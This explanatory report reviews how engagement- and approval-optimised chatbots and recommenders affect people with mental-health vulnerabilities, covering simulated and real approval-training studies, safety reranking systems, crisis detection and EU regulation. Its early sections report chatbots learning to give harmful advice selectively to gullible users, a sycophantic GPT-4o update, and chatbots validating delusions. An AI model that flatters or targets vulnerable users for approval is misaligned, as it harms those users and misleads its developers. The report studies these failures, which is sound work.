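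Judges may be more useful for checking replies before a user reads them than for filtering training data. In the therapy conversations, checking would have blocked most of the harmful replies, but removing the same conversations from the training data did not stop the chatbot from learning to give them. Checking would have worked less well for subtler advice that the judge did not recognise as harmful.

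### How realistic are the users?

The most important limitation is that the researchers decided in advance what users would reward. They told the rating model that some people wanted support for harmful plans, so the experiment can show how training on such ratings changes a chatbot, but not how many real people want that support. The clues to what each user wanted were also much more reliable than in real life, where a trusting person may want honest advice and an independent one may want to be told that drinking is fine.

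The measure of harm could exaggerate the targeting. GPT-4o-mini also scored the chatbot's replies, and on milder topics such as overeating it counted encouragement as harmful only if the user was recognisably gullible. If the chatbot encouraged both groups to overeat, the scores might show harm only to the gullible users. This is unlikely to explain the main result, because the other users gave such encouragement low ratings and the harm was obvious on topics such as drugs and violence.

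The models date from 2024 and are far weaker than those now in use. Newer models usually have more safety training, which might make them harder to corrupt, but they are probably better at picking up clues about users. Williams and colleagues expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective. When they trained models on conversations of up to ten steps, however, harm did not increase noticeably compared with training on one or two steps, which they attribute to unstable training.

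They reply to the charge of unrealistic users that the ratings only have to be realistic for a small minority. They give four reasons why some people would rate harmful replies highly:

- They like having their views confirmed.
- They rate a reply at once, before its bad effects appear.
- They cannot see everything the chatbot does, as in the booking conversations.
- They may deliberately want to make the chatbot behave badly.

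The researchers did not test the chatbots on real people because of the cost and the ethical problems. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead real people about whether answers were correct.

The experiment is a good reply to the objection that most users are sensible, because targeting emerged even when 98% of users were. It is a weaker reply to the doubt about whether chatbots have enough clues to identify exploitable users. If those users are hard to recognise, the chatbot that earns the most approval may give everyone honest advice or be slightly too agreeable with everyone. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that targeting can arise without anyone intending it, but it tells us little about how often this happens in real products.

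### Approval training at Meta and OpenAI

At least one large company, Meta, has published a test of approval training on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe training versions of the Meta AI chatbot partly on "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can attach to replies. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. Users who gave hearts to a share of first-day replies ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week.

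The team trained a model to predict which replies would get a Love reaction (a heart) and combined its score with scores for helpfulness and safety, which had fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3. They then randomly assigned users to one of three versions of the chatbot, which gave the new model's score a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Compared with a weight of zero, a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%.

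In the team's own automated scoring, helpfulness and safety fell when training rewarded hearts. The heart score also sometimes penalised the chatbot for correctly refusing a request, because users seldom give hearts to refusals. The team tried to filter such cases out of the data, but this barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety score to compensate. The version with the heaviest weight on hearts had a more "positive and bubbly" tone, and optimising too hard for the heart score could produce repetitive farewells that sent the user love.

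The random assignment makes this strong evidence that approval training increases approval. The safety scores show that a real company faced the conflict that Williams and colleagues simulated. Han and colleagues did not report whether vulnerable users received worse advice than others. The data would have been large enough to include many such users, since the heart model learned from a million examples, a tenth of which had received a heart. If 2% of those hearts came from exploitable users, that would be 2,000 examples, though most were probably for harmless replies.

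On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI later acknowledged that the new version validated people's doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, which raised concerns about mental health. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI conceded in its first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Before the release, a small group of users had tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific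 test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the users' positive response.

The episode is good evidence that user approval can mislead a company about a model's safety. It is weaker evidence that the ratings caused the problem, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer information, and OpenAI did not publish tests of each change separately. It also does not show that the model singled out vulnerable users. The excessive agreement was noticeable enough for OpenAI to act within days. If it had affected only 2% of users, the company might have taken much longer to find it.

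### Harmful validation in real conversations

Real users seem to approve of some replies that could harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated analysis to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for replies that might distort a person's beliefs, replace the person's own value judgements, or lead them to act against their values. In some conversations, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution or users' claims to a grand spiritual identity.

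Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, which would be fewer than 1,500 in the sample. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, and potentially harmful replies were more common in those conversations. Conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health were riskier than technical ones.

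In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received thumbs-up ratings more often than average. This supports the assumption behind the simulated users that some people reward replies that may harm them. However, some people later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted for them and felt that the words were not their own.

The study does not show that training on ratings caused these replies. Vulnerable people may raise delusional beliefs more often, which gives any agreeable chatbot more chances to confirm them. In most cases the researchers measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm, because a transcript rarely shows what a person did next. The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the people who chose to leave ratings may have changed over that time. Several of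 the researchers work for Anthropic, so they have access to the data but also an interest in how the company's product appears. The finding about thumbs-up ratings is more credible because it is unflattering to the company.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, software that scores replies for use in training by predicting which ones people will prefer. Although this model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, it sometimes gave a higher score to the reply with more potential for harm. Leaving out thumbs-up ratings may therefore not be enough to remove the bias towards agreement.

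Other researchers have tested finished chatbots without examining how developers trained them. Slides on the website of the FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, draw on work by Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025), who evaluated how language models respond in therapy-like situations. According to the slides, these models can encourage delusions and help people plan self-harm, and companies have not disclosed how often people have delusional or harmful conversations. Such tests can show that a chatbot is unsafe for someone with psychosis, but not why. A model might agree with a delusion because it learned to continue a conversation in the same style, because it has instructions to be supportive, or because training rewarded agreement. Tessa, the eating-disorder chatbot, gave dangerous dieting advice with no sign that approval training was involved.

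Williams and colleagues note that some of the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging people to do serious harm involved companies known to optimise for user feedback. One case involved a man who wanted to kill Queen Elizabeth II, and another a man who died by suicide in 2023 after talking to a chatbot from Chai Research. They think Chai's efforts to increase engagement could explain what its chatbot wrote. A few cases can't establish that, particularly when most companies don't disclose whether they train on users' ratings. Comparing the same model before and after such training would provide much stronger evidence, if researchers examined its replies to vulnerable users separately.

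## How could a recommender be made safe for people at risk?

Developers can check every exercise in an app in advance, which they can't do with a chatbot's replies, but they still have to decide which users should get which exercise. Several proposals keep the usual ranking by predicted engagement and add a second step that reorders or filters the list for each user.

### Lowering the scores of risky items

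Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues, who ran the film simulation described earlier, call their second step RankAid. It adjusts an ordinary recommender's prediction of how likely the user is to choose each item:

Score = max(0, relevance − α × v × risk + β × v × therapeutic value)

Relevance is the original prediction. Risk and therapeutic value are ratings of the item, and the vulnerability score v estimates how much at risk the user is at the moment. All four run from 0 to 1. The settings α and β control the strength of the penalty and the bonus respectively, and the "max" stops the score from falling below zero. When v is 0, both adjustments disappear and the ranking stays as it was.

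Suppose an app can show either a bleak article about people who never recovered from a failure or a lesson on planning a walk with a friend. The table uses invented ratings, with α and β both set to 0.2, as in the simulation.

| Item | Relevance | Risk | Therapeutic value | Score at v = 0 | Score at v = 0.5 | Score at v = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleak article | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
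| Lesson on planning a walk | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

The article leads until v reaches two-thirds, and the lesson leads after that.

In the simulation, harmful films fell from 9.2% of the top ten to zero by the time v reached 0.56. At the maximum v, therapeutic films filled 97% of the places, up from 53%. The lists also became less accurate, as measured by NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which compares a list with the best possible ordering and gives most weight to the top places. A perfect list scores 1. If a user likes only one film, a list with that film in third place scores 0.5. RankAid's NDCG fell by about a third, from 0.220 to 0.150.

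Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues consider this loss acceptable, but they had no real users, so they could not see whether people would have stopped using the service. The fall to zero is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers used a language model's labels both to rank the films and to count the harmful ones. The simulation therefore shows that the formula follows the labels, but it did not test whether the labels are right. The researchers instructed the model to count light-hearted comedy as therapeutic, and it gave *Toy Story* 0.85 for therapeutic value. It is unknown whether the film would help someone in a suicidal crisis.

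RankAid lowers the score of a dangerous item but does not ban it. With α at 0.2, an item can lose at most 0.2 points. An item with a relevance of 0.95, maximum risk and no therapeutic value would still score 0.75 for a user in the worst possible crisis, just ahead of the lesson on planning a walk. A higher α would correct the ranking in this example.

RankAid would still give each item a single risk rating and each person a single vulnerability score, so it would penalise sleep restriction as heavily for someone with anorexia as for someone prone to mania if both had the same score.

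### Rating items for each kind of sensitivity

*SafeCRS* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by rating every item separately for each kind of sensitivity. The system is a chatbot that recommends films and games. For films, the paper defines 20 sensitivities, including aversion to gore and sensitivity to self-harm and suicide.

The ratings start from the parents' guide on the film website IMDb, which grades five kinds of content from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). For someone who dislikes gore, violence has a weight of 1, frightening scenes have a weight of 0.3, and the other three kinds don't count. If a film has a 2 for violence and a 3 for frightening scenes, then:

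Risk = (1 × 2 + 0.3 × 3) ÷ (3 × 1.3) = 0.74

The system treats any film with a risk of 0.66 or higher as unsafe for that person. It also uses a website where viewers record specific content, such as a suicide or the death of an animal. If the website has a relevant warning for a film, the system sets that film's risk to 1, however mild its other grades are.

Hao and colleagues then trained language models in two stages. The models first learned from lists of recommendations from which the researchers had removed the unsafe films, with a short reason for each removal. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for naming films that people on Reddit had suggested in reply to the same request, and to penalise them for naming unsafe films, with larger penalties near the top of the list. Matches with the Reddit suggestions are rare, so a model might have learned to avoid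 penalties and ignore what the user wanted. To prevent this, the researchers put the rewards and penalties on a common scale before adding them up.

| System | Unsafe films in the top five | Reddit users' suggestions found in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 44.5% | 7.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.1% | 8.3% |
| SafeCRS (8-billion-parameter Llama model) | 1.2% | 7.7% |

SafeCRS had an advantage over the two OpenAI models, which are no longer the company's newest, because it had been trained on the same risk ratings the researchers used in the test. Human raters partly confirmed the result. They reviewed 150 sets of recommendations from two other versions of SafeCRS and judged fewer than 0.5% of the films unsafe. But when raters checked 50 of the test cases, they found that the films kept as safe answers respected the user's limits in only 74% of them.

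The results give very little evidence about people at risk of self-harm. Only 0.82% of the film conversations involved that sensitivity, which would be about ten of the 1,212 test cases. If every film that SafeCRS suggested in those ten had been unsafe, they would have added only 0.8 percentage points to its overall rate. The researchers also added a sentence to each conversation that stated the sensitivity, such as a request for nothing too graphic, so SafeCRS did not have to work out who was sensitive to what.

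### Approving items one at a time

*SafeScreen* makes safety a condition for showing a video at all. Its test case is video for people with dementia, and it works in four steps:

1. A language model judges how sensitive the person's request is. A caregiver must approve any request of medium or high risk.
2. The system finds three to five videos on YouTube and uses the person's profile to write five or six questions about them. For someone who is sensitive to noise and wants to see cars, it might ask whether a video contains loud engines.
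3. Video-analysis software answers the questions from the first five minutes of a video and notes when each piece of evidence appears.
4. A language model approves or rejects the video. The person sees the first one that passes, or none if all of them fail.

An ordinary recommender fills every slot even when nothing in the library is suitable, so allowing it to show nothing is an improvement.

The researchers tested the system with 30 invented profiles and 90 requests. When the system accepted the first video it checked, that video was YouTube's top search result in only 20.6% of cases. When the system had rejected at least one video, the figure was 7.1%. The paper treats these low figures as evidence that engagement-based rankings often conflict with safety. But the system rejected nothing in the first group, so the mismatch there probably came from how it searched.

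Two researchers with a background in dementia care reviewed 18 cases. They gave the system 4.5 out of 5 for checking the relevant risks and 3.5 for making sensible decisions. No one with dementia watched the videos as part of the evaluation, and the system would have missed a distressing scene in the sixth minute. A health app could avoid missing such scenes by having clinicians review its whole library in advance.

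### Finding the people at risk

All three systems start with information that a real app may not have. RankAid needs other software to supply the vulnerability score, SafeCRS had the added sentence, and SafeScreen had a detailed profile.

The StayWell text-message trial shows that simple keyword detection can work badly. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues set up an alert for replies containing words such as "kill", "die", "hurt" or "gun", or their Spanish equivalents. It went off 20 times, and 19 were false alarms. The software found "kill" in "skills" and "die" in "San Diego", and it flagged a reply from someone whose back hurt. The remaining alert came from a participant who replied to a tip that maybe they could just die. The lead researcher checked that this person was safe and sent details of crisis lines.

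The false alarms did little damage because staff read every flagged message before acting. They did so within 24 hours, which could still be too slow for someone in immediate danger. The trial also could not measure how many people at risk never used any of the words.

Better detection software would still produce many false alarms, because few users are in crisis at any one time. Suppose an app has 10,000 users, of whom 100 are in crisis this week. The table compares two hypothetical detectors.

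| Detector | Crises found | Crises missed | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 80% of crises and wrongly flags 5% of other users | 80 | 20 | 495 | 14% |
| Finds 50% of crises and wrongly flags 1% of other users | 50 | 50 | 99 | 34% |

If staff spent ten minutes on each of the first detector's 575 alarms, they would need 96 hours a week. A much larger share of the same detector's alarms would be right in an app for people who have just left a psychiatric hospital. If 1,000 of the 10,000 users were in crisis, that share would be 64%.

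An alarm that is usually wrong can still be useful if the response to it is mild. Let p be the chance that the user really is in crisis, B the benefit of acting if so, and C the cost of acting if not. Acting is worthwhile when:

p > C ÷ (B + C)

Suppose that replacing the bleak article with the lesson makes a person in crisis 20 points better off and anyone else 1 point worse off. The replacement makes sense once the probability that the user is in crisis exceeds 1/21, or about 5%, so an alarm that is right 14% of the time is good enough. Sending the police to someone's home can do serious harm if the alarm is false, so it would need far stronger evidence.

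RankAid's formula has no separate term for uncertainty, so a developer might enter 0.14 as the vulnerability score of all 575 users the first detector flagged. With α and β at 0.2, all of them would still see the bleak article first, including the 80 in crisis. The developer would have to raise both settings to about 0.95 to put the lesson first.

Restricting people by mistake also causes problems. Someone who is recovering well may want frank accounts of relapse and get only soothing exercises. If users notice that the app changes after an honest message, they may write less honestly next time, which would make risk harder to detect. Valentine and colleagues also warn that a suggestion about serious mental illness can cause distress if it is based on a false positive.

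### What users will share, and how much guidance they want

Detection could improve with more data, but people may not want to provide it. *Personalised Recommendations in Mental Health Apps* (Pieritz, Khwaja and colleagues, 2021) reports a study of 218 adults in Europe who used Foundations, a stress-reduction app with 102 activities, for a week. The researchers randomly assigned participants outside the control group either to fill in a personality questionnaire or to choose at least four of ten kinds of phone data to share. They told both groups that the app would use this information to personalise its suggestions, but the suggestions were random.

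Afterwards, 90.4% of respondents said they would rather fill in a questionnaire than share phone data. Of those asked to choose which data to share, about 72% were willing to share their step count. Only 26% would share Bluetooth and Wi-Fi data and 25% their call history, which are among the most informative kinds of data about a person's social life.

There is fairly good evidence that people prefer answering questions to having their phones tracked, but it comes from questions about personality, which are less sensitive than questions about psychosis or drug use. A vulnerability score would be sensitive even if every input were harmless, because a list of users in crisis could be useful to an advertiser or an abusive partner.

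The same study tested how much guidance people want. Half of the participants outside the control group got a daily email recommending an activity, and the other half got a general reminder to use the app and chose their own activities. Those who chose for themselves completed a median of 19 activities, compared with 7 in the guided group, and gave a larger share of them a thumbs-up. Yet 77.9% of all participants said they would prefer the app to choose for them.

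The researchers had asked everyone to complete at least one activity a day for seven days, so many people in the guided group may have done only the recommended activity each day. Optimising for engagement would favour free choice. But the study did not measure symptoms, so it is unclear which version helped people more, and seven well-chosen activities might do more good than 19 others. Two of the researchers worked for Koa Health, which makes Foundations.

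In the study, participants were more likely than the control group to believe, wrongly, that the activities had been chosen for them, so users' trust is poor evidence that a recommender understands them. In the free-choice group, only about a quarter of activities came from home-screen recommendations. The rest came from the open library, so a safety filter that covered only recommendations would not have affected them.

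### Exclusion rules

Developers can ask people about their health and apply fixed rules to the answers instead of guessing who is vulnerable. Baee, Rucker and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Addressing the Risks and Opportunities*, argue that automated health coaches need safeguards so that they never, for example, tell a person with anorexia to eat less or encourage someone to stay with an abuser. They add that a coach should refer people to other services when it cannot help.

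In a recommender, such a rule would remove an item before ranking begins. The software could then rank the rest, and a removed item could not return, however many people completed it. The rule should also cover the library and the search function.

Clinicians could feasibly check a small library for exercises that might harm some users. Checking 200 exercises against six conditions would take 1,200 decisions, or 20 hours at a minute each. Ginger's coaches had already marked which users each of 170 cards could help, and could at the same time have marked which users it might harm.

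Rules can be too broad. Adapted insomnia therapy seems to help some people with bipolar disorder, so a good rule might allow it with a clinician's support rather than ban it. Developers also have to decide what to do when someone skips a question. Hiding sleep restriction from everyone who has not answered a question about mania would be safe but would withhold a useful treatment from many people. The app could instead ask about mania when a user opens the sleep-restriction lesson, which would also collect the information from fewer people.

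Some users will give wrong answers, perhaps because they are ashamed of their drug use or have undiagnosed bipolar disorder. People's health also changes, so answers collected only at sign-up will gradually become less accurate. Even so, exclusion rules are probably the best first step for a small library, because a clinician can inspect them and they don't rely on software to infer a user's mental state from clicks.

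### Letting users decide what to avoid

Clinicians can't anticipate everything that might upset a particular person. Kovacs and colleagues argue that services should let people avoid sensitive material rather than ban it. They compared 1,000 viewers' average ratings of films with and without blood or gore, and found that the viewers split roughly 57% to 43% over which kind they rated higher.

The Narrative Experiences Online (NEON) website gives people this kind of control. It offers first-hand stories of recovery from mental-health problems, and people can browse them, ask for a random one or let a recommender choose. *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of online recorded recovery narratives* (Slade, Rennick-Egglestone and colleagues, 2024) explains that new users first list content they want to avoid, such as self-harm or violence. The site then hides every story that contains it. Users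 can change the list later, hide individual stories and see warnings before distressing ones. *Perception and appropriation of a web-based recovery narratives intervention* adds that they can unblock stories and leave the site quickly, for example if someone nearby might see the screen.

Content labels cannot cover every cause of distress. *Statistical analysis plans for two randomised controlled trials* points out that a recovery story may upset people who feel they have suffered more than the narrator or coped less well. A story with no violence or self-harm could have this effect, and a reader might not expect it.

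Controls also fail if the service does not apply them. Kovacs and colleagues cite women with infertility who kept seeing fertility-related advertisements on YouTube after trying to opt out. Like user reports, controls work better for insensitive items than for unsafe ones, because some people may want to see the unsafe ones.

An app could strengthen its user controls by letting people set limits while they are well and delaying any attempt to remove them. Someone recovering from an alcohol problem could block drinking stories in the morning, and the app could wait 24 hours after a request to lift the block. This resembles the betting study in which people opted out of marketing in advance. But a delay would override what the person wants at that moment, so the app should explain it when they set the limit.

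### Human guides

Unlike a ranking formula, a person can ask users questions before recommending an app. In the trial by Dwyer and colleagues, a trained staff member called a digital navigator reviewed a week of survey answers and phone data with each participant in one group. The navigator looked for symptoms that seemed linked to difficulty functioning, then recommended one of four apps, for mindfulness, mood tracking, insomnia or fitness. The other group chose from the same four apps without help.

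Guided users of the mood-tracking app spent more time on it, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.36). Of the 82 people who enrolled, 35 dropped out, in nearly equal numbers from the two groups. The trial is weak evidence that guidance increases use, and almost no evidence about safety, because the researchers designed it mainly to study engagement.

A guide's main advantage may be that they can ask users about ambiguous data, such as phone activity at 4 am. However, guides are expensive and can also make mistakes. An app with many users might reserve them for people whose answers trigger an exclusion rule or who report feeling worse.

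### Better targets than clicks

Rules and guides can keep dangerous items away from someone, but the software still has to rank the rest. It could rank them by user ratings instead of clicks, but *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* warns that people may rate a health message highly without changing their behaviour, and that an effective message can be unappealing or even distressing.

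Mood ratings are a closer measure of health, but Baee and colleagues note that some people understate or overstate their feelings on such scales. A constant bias matters little if the software compares each person only with their own earlier ratings, as StayWell's did, but a changing bias is more serious. If a low rating leads to a phone call from staff or a restricted library, people who want neither may learn to answer "6" on their worst days. As with the runs of nines in mania, the software would then record an improvement while the person got worse.

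Symptom questionnaires are harder to misread, but they are slow. If a user completes ten exercises in the two weeks that the PHQ-9 covers and their score rises by four points, the software cannot determine which exercise, if any, was responsible. Developers could find out by offering many similar users one of two approved exercises at random and comparing the two groups' later scores, including those of people who stopped using the app.

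Asking users directly about harm can reveal some of what engagement data misses. After each story, NEON asked users how hopeful it had left them feeling. In 178 of the 2,028 ratings from the psychosis trial, or about 9%, users reported feeling less hopeful. If success had been measured by completed stories, those 178 would have counted as successes. However, users left more than a third of the stories they requested unrated, and those who were most upset may have been the least likely to answer.

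The app could apply these measures in a fixed order. It would first remove items that are unsafe for the user, then prefer the remaining items with the best effect on symptoms among similar people. It would use predicted completions only to choose between items that seem equally helpful. Engagement would still count, but extra clicks could not offset harm.

### Testing a recommender by diagnosis

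The NEON researchers ran separate trials for people with and without recent experience of psychosis. Slade and colleagues randomly assigned 739 adults who had experienced psychosis in the past five years to get access immediately or after a year. A parallel trial enrolled 1,023 people with other mental-health problems. Both trials measured quality of life on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Trial | Benefit after a year | 95% confidence interval |
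|---|---|---|
| Psychosis in the past five years | 0.07 | −0.07 to 0.21 |
| Other mental-health problems | 0.13 | 0.01 to 0.26 |

Slade and colleagues recommend the site for the second group but not the first. But the difference between the two results could easily be due to chance, so the table does not show that people with psychosis benefit less. Both benefits were also below 0.25, which the researchers had set in the psychosis trial as the smallest difference that would matter to patients.

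In the psychosis trial, the researchers judged that the site had caused no serious adverse events. They recorded 107 unrelated events among people with access and 116 among those waiting. But they recorded only serious events, such as hospital admissions, and acknowledge that this prevents a firm conclusion about safety. Other health-care costs averaged £720 more per person in the group with access, although the uncertainty range just included zero. If the increase was real, the stories may have encouraged people to seek help they needed, or made some of them worse.

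NEON compared a whole website with a waiting list, so it cannot show whether the recommender made good recommendations. A trial of the recommender itself would give everyone the same app and the same exclusion rules, and vary only the ranking. Within each diagnosis, researchers could randomly assign half the participants to ranking by predicted completions and half to ranking by expected improvement in symptoms. The main outcomes would be symptoms and all adverse events, including minor ones. An independent board could stop the trial for one diagnosis while it continued for the others.

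The trial would have to be large. Suppose 5% of people with a given diagnosis get worse under the safer ranking and 10% under the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 435 people in each group, or 870 per diagnosis. NEON recruited 739 people with experience of psychosis in just under a year, so recruiting 870 is ambitious but possible. Testing whether the ranking affects people with one diagnosis more than those with another would take considerably more people.

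## What does the law require?

No general law in the United States, the UK or the European Union requires wellness app developers to run a trial like that before their apps recommend exercises. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets the most detailed duties on recommenders, but these apply only to the largest online services. Mental-health apps mostly come under laws on medical devices, privacy and consumer protection, which have little to do with how an app ranks its content.

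### Duties on the largest platforms

The DSA's strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of its population. TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and YouTube all qualify. Article 34 requires these companies to assess serious risks from their services, including risks to mental well-being, and to consider how their recommenders contribute. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce those risks.

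According to *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026), the law requires a company that runs a video feed to examine how its recommender might lead someone from a first video to a harmful sequence, and whether its safeguards interrupt that sequence. In its 2025 risk assessment, TikTok acknowledged that watching many similar videos may harm people even when each video follows the rules. It rated the risk remaining after safeguards as "medium".

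Isola finds the support for that rating weak. TikTok gave a single set of ratings to a broad category of risks, which also included dangerous challenges and social comparison. Its evidence included the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But TikTok's main safeguard against repetition, which it calls dispersion, spaces out videos that the rules allow. Removal figures therefore don't show whether someone is getting several permitted videos in a row on the same bleak theme. The developer of a health app would make a similar mistake by counting deleted exercises to judge the app's safety when the danger came from recommending sound exercises to people they didn't suit.

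### The case against TikTok's feed

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission, which enforces these duties, announced that it had preliminarily found TikTok in breach of both (press release IP/26/2361). The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* explains that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. Repeated videos about sadness, isolation or body image can then harm users' mental health, especially that of vulnerable adults and minors.

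Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that investigators studied TikTok's internal records and some 20,000 videos, and consulted mental-health clinicians and system-design specialists. They deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day". Officials told journalists that dispersion was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while.

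According to the press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), the button is weak because the algorithm gives viewing time priority over a user's choice to see less of something. This fits the explanation that Griffiths and colleagues suggested for the feeds of people with eating disorders. The Commission's evidence may well be stronger, because it had access to company records that those researchers lacked. Outsiders cannot yet check that evidence, because the Commission keeps its testing methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them.

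The Commission wants TikTok to:

- rely more on what users explicitly say they want
- stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations
- make the controls easier to find and use
- test the algorithm regularly

These changes would probably help most with content that people watch but do not want, and less when an illness shapes what someone asks for. For example, a person with anorexia might explicitly choose dieting videos, and the feed would still supply them.

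TikTok rejected the findings. It called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct control over what they see, according to AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026), a Reuters story.

Martin also describes an internal TikTok review, first reported by Bloomberg, about Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. According to the review, Nasca was in a control group of about 10% of users, from whom TikTok withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. His case alone cannot show that those changes would have prevented his death. But clinical researchers who withheld a safeguard from some patients would normally need the patients' consent and an independent board to watch for harm.

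Officials called the case a "scene setter" for the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026. The Act would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children, but it would not give adults with bipolar disorder the same protection.

### Findings on addictive design

The November finding followed two others in 2026 about design features that keep people using an app. The first, announced on 6 February, covered TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it, and its screen-time tools were easy to dismiss. The Commission suggested that TikTok disable infinite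 scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender.

A recommender system designed to maximise engagement would count frequent opens as a success, whereas the Commission treats them as a possible warning sign. Either interpretation can be wrong, since the man in the earlier example who opened a recovery app during cravings might have been using it compulsively or getting help.

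On 10 July, the European Commission announced a second, similar finding about Instagram and Facebook (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). It noted that links to mental-health resources on a separate safety page did not seem to reduce the risk enough. The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) argues that the legal basis for this is open to challenge and treats the announcement as largely strategic and symbolic.

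These findings come before any formal decision that a company broke the law. Before the Commission can issue one, the company may inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing, and a board of national regulators gives its view. The decision can include a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. TikTok's parent, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for revenue of $186 billion in 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). If the cap applied to the whole group, the largest possible fine on that revenue would be about $11 billion.

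Isola told Stokel-Walker in February that earlier cases had taken a year or more after this stage. In a monthly roundup on 30 November, the European Commission (2026) still described the finding about TikTok's feed as preliminary, and it appears to have made no final decision on any of the three findings by early December. The delay has drawn criticism in Germany. In *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie counts five preliminary findings against TikTok in all, with no far-reaching consequences so far, and argues that the Commission could already intervene.

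### Why most health apps fall outside these duties

Few mental-health apps have anywhere near 45 million monthly users in the EU. Many would also fall outside the DSA rules that apply to platforms of any size, because the law defines an online platform as a service that stores content supplied by its users and shares it with the public. This definition excludes apps that show only their own exercises.

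If the developer adds a public forum, it could take on some lighter duties, such as explaining in its terms how the forum's recommender works, though small companies are exempt from most of them. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission has designated the general-purpose chatbot ChatGPT a very large online search engine, so OpenAI now has duties of this kind too.

The proposed Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission published on 11 November 2026, would cover far more companies. The Commission's *Making your online experience fairer* (2026) presents it as a way to tackle unfair commercial practices online. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would forbid any trader to design an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise to "materially distort" their economic behaviour. The ban would apply to mental-health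 apps of any size.

Several other parts of the proposal could affect people at risk:

- Consumers could turn off features that encourage excessive use, such as endless scrolling, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026).
- Traders could not use profiles built on health data to target advertisements.
- The definition of a vulnerable consumer would include people whose judgement is impaired by a grave misfortune or circumstance, as well as those with a disability.

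According to the blog, the Commission considered a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but left it out. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome many of the proposal's ideas but question whether the text is clear enough to protect people. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that the proposal leaves users with too much of the work of protecting themselves. That objection is especially serious for someone in a manic episode, who may see no reason to turn anything off.

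The proposal is not law, and the European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on it. Its rules would apply only 12 months after the act came into force. Even then, showing someone an unsuitable exercise in an app they have already paid for might not count as distorting their *economic* behaviour. Existing EU consumer law has a similar limit, although in its 2021 guidance the Commission interpreted economic behaviour broadly enough to include a decision to keep scrolling.

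### When an app counts as a medical device

Medical-device law requires more of developers, including evidence of safety, warnings about who should not use the product, and reports of serious injuries. Whether it applies depends mainly on what the developer intends the software to do, which regulators judge largely from the developer's own claims.

| | Software is a device if its maker intends it to | Software normally left out |
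|---|---|---|
| US | diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease or condition | Software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease |
| EU | diagnose, prevent, monitor, predict, treat or alleviate disease, among other purposes | Lifestyle and well-being software |
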